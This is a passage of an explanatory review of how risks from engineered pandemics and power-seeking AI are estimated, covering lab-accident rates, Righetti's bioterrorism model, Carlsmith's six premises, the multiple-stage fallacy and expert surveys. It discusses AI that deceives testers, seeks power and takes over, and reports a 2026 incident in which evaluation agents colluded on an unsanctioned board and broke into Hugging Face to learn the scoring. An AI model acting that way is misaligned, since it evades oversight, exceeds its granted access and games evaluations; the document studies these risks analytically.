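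In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to almost every change. They called the tenfold reduction arbitrary and said no data supported the 100-fold reduction for quarantine. They thought clinical studies supported a five- to eightfold reduction in infectiousness for vaccinated and treated workers, not a 100-fold one. They also said Fouchier had counted some protection twice. The 0.2% infection rate already partly reflects vaccines and prompt treatment, which many of the workers had.

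Their statistical objection concerns the absence of viral infections. If n laboratory-years pass without an infection, the true rate could be as high as 3/n, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. For 2,044 laboratory-years, this upper limit is 0.15%, close to the original 0.2% and three times the limit Fouchier used. The proper limit would be higher still, since many of those laboratory-years did not involve viruses or high containment.

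The safeguards also depend on one another. Antiviral drugs and quarantine help only if someone notices the exposure. If together they make a noticed infection 10,000 times less likely to spread, but one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the overall risk falls only about tenfold. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of high containment, believing it to be harmless, so the precautions in the original laboratory could not protect people elsewhere.

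Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to an unusually careful one. He also noted that a decade of similar experiments had produced no recorded infections. But even a laboratory with a 0.2% chance of an infection each year has a 98% chance of going ten years without one, so this record barely helps to decide between the estimates.

He also argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that if three-quarters of such strains were harmless to people, the risk would fall only fourfold. Such a difference between ferrets and people would also weaken the main public health argument for the experiments, that they help identify dangerous strains in nature.

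Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only four recorded infections. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.05% and 0.5%. They noted that their result might be too high for reasons such as better safeguards, or too low for reasons such as weaker standards in some other countries. The chance of spread is harder to estimate. According to Merler and colleagues, none of the 11 infections reported across all containment levels between 2004 and 2010 spread to anyone else, but none involved a virus, so they provide little evidence about influenza.

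Millett and Snyder-Beattie base their laboratory model on Gryphon Scientific's estimate of 0.002% to 0.1% a year for all American research of this kind. That estimate offers a partial check on Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates and on Fouchier's. The funding pause potentially affected about 18 projects. If we treat each as one laboratory, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates give roughly 0.2% to 2% a year, while Fouchier's highest rate gives about 0.00000005%. Gryphon's range is below Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but even its lowest figure is over 30,000 times Fouchier's.

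### Lone attackers with help from AI

Modelling attacks requires an estimate of how many people would attempt one, which is harder to obtain than an accident rate. Righetti (2025) attempted such an estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. The report covers attacks by one to five people not directed by a state or terrorist organisation. It defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a disease that spreads between people and kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

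Righetti divided potential attackers into three groups. Where the table has an arrow, the figure after it is the estimate for a world in which AI gives substantial help.

| Input | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
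| Share of these who would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Righetti's tables label the third row as the share of people caught or stopped, but the calculation treats it as the share who succeed.)

About 20,000 of the biologists could carry out an attack without AI (150,000 × 20% × 67%). At 0.3 attempts per million, they account for a 0.6% chance of an attack each year, and the other two groups add about 0.2%. Righetti assumed that one attack in five would cause an epidemic, which gives an annual chance of 0.16%. The published estimate, from simulations that vary all the inputs, is 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%.

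In the AI scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by ten percentage points, and a panel of experts judges that AI helps such people produce satisfactory attack plans. Righetti estimated that if both happened and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%.

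Part of this increase arises because Righetti doubled the attempt rate for everyone without a doctorate in biology, assuming that more people would try if they expected to succeed. With the original attempt rates and the other inputs unchanged, the result is about 0.7%. The help with planning does not change the third row of the table, because Righetti assumed that the lower ability of the additional people who could now make a virus would offset it.

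The attempt rate is the weakest input. Estimates were about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year based on past cases of people seeking unconventional weapons, and about 0.1 based on a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents. Survey answers ranged from about 0.01 to 100. Righetti chose 0.03, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may also miss many plots. They list about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

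Six experts and five superforecasters (generalists with strong records of accurate forecasting) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% a year without AI help (range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (range 0.1% to 3.3%). This is only limited support for Righetti's figures, because the reviewers started from Righetti's model and evidence.

### What experts expect from AI and safeguards

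The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked a larger group, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants judged the probability of the whole event, including accidents and attacks by states. The median expert gave 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

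Righetti's estimates are not independent of these, since the same survey informed several inputs to the model. The two sets of figures also have different thresholds and cover different attackers, so their similarity is weak evidence that either is right.

The experts also considered a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk in that world was 1.25%, which fell to 0.4% with hardened, proprietary AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. On these figures, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But 1.25% is lower than their 1.5% estimate for a good test score, even though a world where half of non-experts can make a virus seems more dangerous. The experts' estimates may therefore be several times too high or too low.

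Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. This result would put the risk at 1.5% only if a high test score means that AI gives real help in a laboratory, and later evidence casts doubt on that.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a trial by the non-profit Active Site, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with help from either a mid-2025 AI model or the internet. Only 5% to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and AI made no significant difference. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it does not show how much newer models would help. Still, it suggests that AI models can match expert virologists on a test well before they can make novices competent in a laboratory.

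It is also unclear how much competence matters. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. If the main obstacle is that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, giving millions more people the ability would add less risk than their number suggests. But even a very low rate of attempts could matter if enough people had the ability. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge is the real barrier.

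### Powerful and weak actors

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) explains why a few powerful actors might account for most of the risk. In their model, actors' power follows a power-law distribution, so a few have far more than the rest. An actor's chance of completing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve.

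In a simplified example, ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance of completing any step, and a million weak ones each have a 20% chance. If an attack takes ten steps and everyone tries once, we should expect about 3.5 successes from the powerful actors and 0.1 from the weak ones. If it takes six steps, we should expect about 5 from the powerful actors and 64 from the weak ones. Removing four steps makes the weak actors the main danger, although nobody's skill has changed.

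The same shift appears in Righetti's model. Without AI, biologists with doctorates are less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks. With AI, their share of the attacks falls to about a fifth, and science and engineering graduates account for 60%.

This shift occurs only if no step stops almost all weak actors. If each weak actor had a one-in-a-million chance of completing one of the six steps in the example, the million actors together would have about 0.0003 expected successes, and help with the other steps would hardly matter. Montague (2023) argues that biological attacks contain one step that is massively harder than all the others. Righetti cites Montague on the serious difficulty of learning whether an engineered virus would spread among people, since the necessary tests carry a high risk of detection and laboratory results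 may be a poor guide.

Righetti's model gives attackers a fairly good chance of overcoming this difficulty. Righetti assumes a 40% chance that some known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then starts an epidemic. These multiply to 16%, which Righetti rounds to 20%. The survey participants had split into two camps over whether such a design exists, so Righetti relied heavily on private conversations with experts. If the true figure were 2% rather than 20%, every estimate of epidemic risk in the report would be ten times lower.

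### From 100,000 deaths to extinction

None of these studies estimates the chance of extinction. Lipsitch and Inglesby's worst case, 1.4 billion deaths, would have left four-fifths of humanity alive. Righetti assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. In a more severe scenario, where AI also helps discover new viruses, the average is 10 million and the range extends to 100 million, just over 1% of the people alive today. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is lower still, and would include a human-caused epidemic as deadly as the 2009 influenza pandemic, which killed at least 100,000 people.

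To get the risk of existential catastrophe, we multiply such an estimate by Baum's second factor, the chance that the event is severe enough. Ord estimates this risk for engineered pandemics at about 3% per century, or roughly 0.03% a year. To match his estimate, one in ten of these epidemics would have to end in existential catastrophe at the experts' baseline of 0.3% a year, or one in 50 at 1.5% a year.

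One in ten is a demanding assumption. Participants in the 2008 conference survey gave a median probability of 10% for an engineered pandemic that kills more than a billion people by 2100, and 2% for one that causes extinction, according to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*. These medians suggest that one in five of the billion-death pandemics would kill everyone. For one in ten to hold, half of all human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths would then have to kill a billion. Participants in the 2025 survey seem to have expected a much smaller share to do so. Righetti notes that they considered human-caused epidemics with over 100 million deaths far less likely than the record of natural epidemics would imply.

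Someone who accepts the survey's figures for 2028 can still defend Ord's estimate, but only by assuming that later decades will be much more dangerous, perhaps because states or well-equipped groups learn to make pathogens far deadlier than anything a lone attacker could produce. That person would also have to assume that a pandemic would kill everyone, or that the survivors would never rebuild.

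Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that one in 10,000 laboratory pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe. With the baseline of 0.3% a year, the risk would be 0.003% per century. Using one in 10,000 instead of one in ten lowers the result a thousandfold, whereas the AI capabilities in the survey raise it only fivefold.

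## Multiplying the steps from advanced AI to existential catastrophe

Researchers who model the steps to a pandemic can take some of their probabilities from records. Nobody has records of the later steps to an AI catastrophe, so a step model for AI consists almost entirely of subjective probabilities. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. Carlsmith estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which AI systems seek power over people in ways nobody intended, because power is useful for almost any goal, and humanity permanently loses control. He leaves out misuse of AI by people.

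### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand with reasonable accuracy what they would gain by acquiring power. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

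| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
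| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons on both sides for most of these numbers. Incentives to build systems with planning and strategic awareness might be weak if collections of specialised systems can do most jobs without them. On the third premise, he expects it to be very hard to make a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, since developers select for measurable behaviour and do not directly control or understand a system's goals. But a system only has to behave safely in the situations it actually meets, and testing should expose many problems before release. He doubts that systems will often deceive their testers successfully.

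For the fourth premise, Carlsmith expects smaller failures to serve as warnings, but he also expects the least careful developers to press ahead and put pressure on the others. The damage threshold is fairly low, at about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. For comparison, he cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A failure at the threshold is still very far from disempowering humanity, so he puts the fifth premise at only 40%.

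He warns that the result is unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new probabilities for the premises. If he had become certain of the first premise and changed nothing else, the product would have been 7.9%, or 9.9% if he had become certain of the first two. So faster AI progress alone cannot explain the change. He must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the last four premises, or given more weight to catastrophes in which not all six premises hold.

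His essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) describes one source of the pessimism. For years he accepted the arguments intellectually but had a gut feeling that life would go on as normal, and he came to trust that feeling less. The essay also explains why anyone who is confident of being more worried later should be more worried already. If someone now gives an event a probability p, the chance they assign to later holding a probability of at least q should not exceed p/q. A person at 5% should therefore see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%.

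### The same premises in other hands

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers to give their own probabilities for the premises. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve reviewers, including some added later, with their probabilities and main objections. The forecasting company Good Judgment then gave superforecasters almost the same survey. Carlsmith published their results, which date from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table shows a selection, with the premises numbered as above.

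| Source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters, median | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
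| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used only three premises and gave the highest estimate, above 77%, which is nearly four million times Thorstad's. The median of the twelve reviewers' estimates is about 3% and the mean is about 17%, so a summary of their views depends heavily on which average is used.

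One or two steps can account for much of a disagreement. Thorstad's result is so low mainly because he gives 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth. If he had given each 40%, as in the original report, his result would be 0.7%. The philosopher David Wallace, who is not in the table, arrived at 2% because he thought there was only a 10% chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070. His remaining answers imply a risk of 17% if such systems do become possible.

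The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises but far lower probabilities to the rest. Some of that gap reflects a disagreement about values, since they gave only 40% to the premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. *Superforecasting the premises* also reports that their medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall answer. Such a mismatch can arise even if every forecaster multiplies correctly, because the median of the products need not equal the product of the medians. It can also arise if forecasters' direct estimates of the overall probability differ from what their answers to the individual steps imply.

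Their answers to other questions raise similar doubts about consistency. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2070, but an 80% chance of APS systems by then. Carlsmith accepts that the definitions differ but questions whether they differ enough to justify the gap. He moved his estimates only somewhat towards those of the superforecasters, partly because their written arguments did not persuade him.

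### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that the method itself produces low numbers. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 2% chance. Six stages averaging 52% multiply to about 2%, and 52% sounds like a cautious estimate for almost any stage. Trump won the nomination, which does not prove that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the example shows how moderate probabilities for each stage can multiply to an extreme one.

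Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sees three errors in multiplying steps this way. The first, which Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, is failing to imagine how the world would look if the earlier stages had happened. For example, a candidate who has won most of the early contests is much stronger than they looked the summer before. Similarly, if AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage despite all efforts to prevent it, those efforts were probably weak, which makes the next failure more likely.

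The second error is reluctance to use high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that in late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which might break down into an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. People who have learned to fear overconfidence may hesitate to give a number like 90%. If six steps each deserve 90%, their product is 53%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% gets 26%.

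The third error is treating a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Carlsmith acknowledges that this applies to his argument, so his product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive, or systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Kokotajlo seems to have added much more, since his six answers multiply to 44% but his overall estimate is 65%.

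Soares took this objection further. He argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. He thought humanity could fail at alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend) even if it were not especially hard, because governments and companies would handle the problem incompetently and ignore the warnings. Lifland likewise wanted the analysis to focus on how humanity could reach a safe state, instead of how it could avoid one particular disaster. This choice greatly affects the estimate. The probability of catastrophe is 26% if catastrophe requires six events with an 80% chance each, but 74% if survival requires them.

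### Carlsmith's replies and the opposite bias

Carlsmith tried to guard against these biases by restating the argument with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%. He also restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe. He acknowledges that these checks are weak, because he was already used to the six premises and deliberately kept his numbers consistent. The restatement about avoiding catastrophe also does not answer Soares's objection, because it keeps the original structure, in which a single favourable step is enough to save humanity.

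His stronger reply is that a single overall estimate has biases too. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that if a claim isn't broken into steps, people can miss how many things must be true for it to hold. People often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The story of an AI that deceives its makers, escapes and takes over may seem likely because it is vivid, even though each added detail can only lower its probability. Carlsmith had some of this doubt about his own argument, which he described as "a very specific way things could go", and he noted that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

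*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many routes to an event can also inflate an estimate, because slightly overestimating each route can make the event look much too likely. If six independent routes to disaster each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. If the true chance of each is 2%, the total is 11%. A forecaster who avoids very low probabilities will therefore overestimate the total, for the same reason that avoiding very high ones leads to underestimates when steps are multiplied.

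So neither structure is neutral. We could measure the bias by randomly assigning some people to estimate the probability of each step and others to estimate the probability of the conclusion directly. Asking one person for both is less informative, because they can adjust one answer to fit the other.

### Mean, median and correlation

Each premise so far has had a single probability, but most people are unsure of those probabilities. Suppose that each of six steps is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, and that learning the right value for one step reveals nothing about the others. The number of high steps then determines the risk:

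| Steps at 90% | Chance of this case | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.66% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.073% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.0081% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 0.0009% |
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.0001% |

The median risk is 0.07%, but the mean is 0.5^6, or 1.6%, more than twenty times as high. Over half of the mean comes from the rare case in which all six steps are at 90%. A single step at 10% keeps the product at or below 10% however high the other steps are, so high and low values do not cancel out.

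The mean is the right number for someone who must decide now without learning more. If we are equally likely to face a risk of 1% or 99%, the chance of disaster is 50%. The median is the level that the risk would be about as likely to fall above as below if we learned the true value of every step.

Now suppose that the six steps are all high together or all low together. Half the time the risk is 53%, and half the time it is 0.0001%, so the mean is about 27%. The estimate for each step is unchanged, but the probability of catastrophe is 17 times as high as before.

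This problem remains even when the probabilities are conditional. Conditional probabilities account for the effect of one event on the next, such as a serious AI failure making a worse one more likely, but not for correlated errors in the estimates. Someone who is too optimistic about how well companies respond to danger will probably be too optimistic about premises 3, 4 and 5. Carlsmith also tried drawing each premise's probability at random from a range, which narrowed the spread of results somewhat, but he noted that this missed some correlations.

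The same issue arises when a model multiplies the chances that successive layers of protection fail. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that, in such a model, the probability of doom is higher than it first appears for someone who has no idea whether each layer will hold, because of how the layers are related. Four layers that each have a 50% chance of failing would all fail about 6% of the time if they were unrelated, but 50% of the time if they could fail only through the same flaw.

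### Froolow's "Dissolving" AI risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay posted online under the name Froolow, health economist Alex Bates argues that AI researchers have overlooked this skew and that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world. Bates asked 42 readers of three online forums to estimate probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's steps. The questions had no 2070 deadline, and the calculation assumed that someone would build advanced AI. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

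Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed for estimating the chance that humanity is alone in the universe. A computer picked one respondent's answer for the first step, another's for the second and so on, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% happens to match the mean in the example above, but it is a geometric mean of odds, which very low values pull down strongly.

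Critics objected to both the average and the shuffling. Figures that Bates gave in reply allow us to separate the two effects:

| Calculation | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers shuffled between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Most of the fall from 17.3% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average, which lowers the shuffled result sixfold. There is some evidence that the geometric mean of odds works well for combining different people's forecasts of one event. But Bates interprets the results as a range of possible worlds with different risks, and on that interpretation the ordinary mean gives the probability of catastrophe. Correlation between the steps also hardly changes the geometric mean. In the six-step example, the true probability rises from 1.6% to 27% when the steps vary together instead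 of separately, but the geometric mean stays near 0.1%.

Shuffling lowers the ordinary mean by a further factor of 1.8. It combines one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about containing a dangerous AI, which breaks up the consistently pessimistic sets of answers that produce the highest risks. This might remove a bias if people's answers are consistent because of their general mood, but it discards information if they have noticed a real connection between the steps. Bates accepted that correlation was a serious limitation and might have roughly halved the result.

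The headline estimate also depends on a few extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

Bates's main point partly holds despite these objections. An average can hide two very different situations that call for different actions. For example, suppose a house has a 10% yearly risk of fire on average, but the risk is 50% if a particular careless electrician wired it and 1% if anyone else did. The owner should find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance. The comparison works less well for AI because the survey measured disagreement between people, and the spread of their opinions may differ greatly from the spread of risks that the evidence supports. It is also unclear how anyone could find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

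### Fault trees

A fault tree, which works backwards from a disaster, can combine steps that must all occur with alternatives of which any one is enough. Where several conditions are all necessary, an "and" gate multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of several independent causes is sufficient, an "or" gate gives

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Carlsmith's argument is in effect a tree with a single "and" gate, meaning that every step must occur for the catastrophe to happen. Adding two independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 3% chance, would raise the total from 5.1% to 10.7%.

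Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum built a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is superintelligent, or far more capable than humans. The tree shows which combinations of events would lead to catastrophe and where people could intervene. In a tree of this kind, an "and" gate might require both that the AI has dangerous goals and that people fail to contain it, while an "or" gate below it lists the ways containment could fail.

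A fault tree makes the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares easier to examine, because each would have to show which gates they disagree about, but it still needs a probability for every branch. The simple formulas also assume independence. As Beard and colleagues note, a fault tree starts from the coincidence of independent events. If rushed development would cause both dangerous goals and weak containment, the tree has to include the rush as a separate cause, or it will underestimate the chance that both occur.

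### What events have made checkable

All six of Carlsmith's premises were predictions when he wrote in 2021, but developments since then provide direct evidence about the first two. AI models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. There are clearly strong incentives to build planning systems. It is less clear whether any current model fully meets the APS definition, partly because the definition is loose. Thorstad had asked for more clarity about planning and strategic awareness.

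Researchers can make such conditions more precise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with narrower claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test that claim experimentally before any disaster occurs.

An incident in July 2026 bears on the third and fourth premises. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

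This shows that AI agents can cooperate to gain access that nobody meant them to have. It weakens the objection that such behaviour is purely hypothetical, but falls far short of confirming the fourth premise, which requires deployed systems to cause over a trillion dollars of damage. It also doesn't show how hard it will be to prevent such behaviour in stronger systems.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that his main argument in January 2025 was that an AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks that people who have studied the subject answered his earlier objections long ago. Although he learned of the more disturbing aspects of the Hugging Face incident after he began writing, he remains too uncertain to argue for any particular level of risk.

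For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to learn which future events would change people's minds about AI risk, and turned their answers into 75 questions with clear criteria. Eight forecasters then judged how much the answer to each question would change their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, on a scale where 100% would settle the matter. One question, which scored 1.6%, was whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend over $5 million trying to disable an AI that has hacked systems, manipulated people or sought power in some other way. The highest score was 6.3%, for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, so even the most useful early signs would leave these forecasters with most of their uncertainty.

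Confirming the first two premises would not bring the estimates together either. If we set both to 100% and leave the rest unchanged, Carlsmith's original numbers give 9.9% and the superforecasters' medians give 0.3%. The ratio between them grows from about 25 to 34, because the superforecasters had already given these premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith had. In practice, the probabilities of the later premises should change too, because developers will have had less time to make APS systems safe if the systems arrive in the 2020s than if they arrive in the 2060s.

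Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most over the fifth premise, to which he gave 40% and they gave 5%. Smaller failures can show how quickly people notice and correct dangerous behaviour, but nobody has observed a trillion-dollar failure, so there is no record of how often one would grow into permanent disempowerment. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, likewise finds little empirical evidence for assessing catastrophic risk from AI, so experts rely on their best guesses. The sixth premise is a value judgement, so observing permanent disempowerment would not settle whether it is true.

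## Asking panels of experts and forecasters

An estimate based on judgement depends heavily on who makes it, so researchers often ask many people and report the average or median answer. This reduces noise, meaning errors that differ from person to person, because some people's overestimates offset other people's underestimates. It cannot reduce a bias that everyone shares. If b is the shared bias, σ is the typical size of individual errors and n is the number of people, the typical error of the average is

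√(b² + σ²/n),

provided that the individual errors are unrelated.

Estimates of existential risk often differ by factors of ten or more, so their errors are easiest to measure in powers of ten. Suppose everyone tends to overestimate a risk tenfold (b = 1), and individual answers typically vary by a further factor of ten in either direction (σ = 1). One person's estimate will typically be wrong by a factor of about 26. The geometric average of 100 people's estimates will be wrong by a factor of about 10, and adding more people will hardly help.

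*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal survey of participants at a conference on such risks in Oxford in July 2008. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 19% from all causes, 5% from AI and 2% from an engineered pandemic. The AI and pandemic figures add up to little more than a third of the overall figure, though medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total.

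People who travel to a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most experts do, and a larger conference would have had the same bias. An informal questionnaire also gives people little reason to think hard about their answers and little chance to hear why others disagree.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people more time, money and discussion in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some experts specialised in a particular danger, such as AI or pathogens, and others in existential risk generally.

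Most forecasting tournaments pay people for accuracy, using a formula called a scoring rule to grade each forecast once the outcome is known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and early events that indicate long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The organisers therefore also offered bonuses for writing persuasive reasons and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, both of which they could judge within months. The second bonus encourages careful thought if participants believe that well-informed people tend to get close to the truth, because they will then try to work out the true risk in order to predict what others will say. But a participant who thinks the others share a bias can earn more by predicting the biased answer,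 so the bonus does not correct shared bias.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote a post on the AI results, describes a four-stage process. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined a team from their own group, moved to a mixed team of experts and superforecasters, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts along the way. Each team also summarized the best argument for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and its main disagreements.

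The organisers feared that discussing the worst pathogen outcomes could generate dangerous information, so they asked about them only in surveys before and after the tournament, and did not ask for reasons. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports these answers, and the table combines them with the tournament's other final forecasts. The experts are AI specialists in the first two rows and biology specialists in the rest. Extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

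| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% within five years | 10.25% | 4% | 3 |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 10% within five years | 3% | 0.8% | 4 |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |

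Baum's formula, which multiplies the chance of an event by the chance that it is severe enough, shows that the groups disagree about AI and pathogens in different ways. The AI experts' medians imply that 25% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' medians imply 18%, so they disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For engineered pathogens, the experts' medians imply 33% and the superforecasters' about 1.3%. Most of the hundredfold gap between their extinction estimates therefore comes from disagreement about what would happen after a pandemic had killed a tenth of humanity, the question on which past outbreaks offer the least evidence. These ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what individuals believe.

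The biology experts' forecasts of smaller events make their extinction estimate harder to explain. They expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people by 2050, while the superforecasters expected 0.68. The experts' median forecast for biological attacks that kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero for both states and other attackers, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks in total. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. The experts may also have been thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen, or of dangers that arise after 2050.

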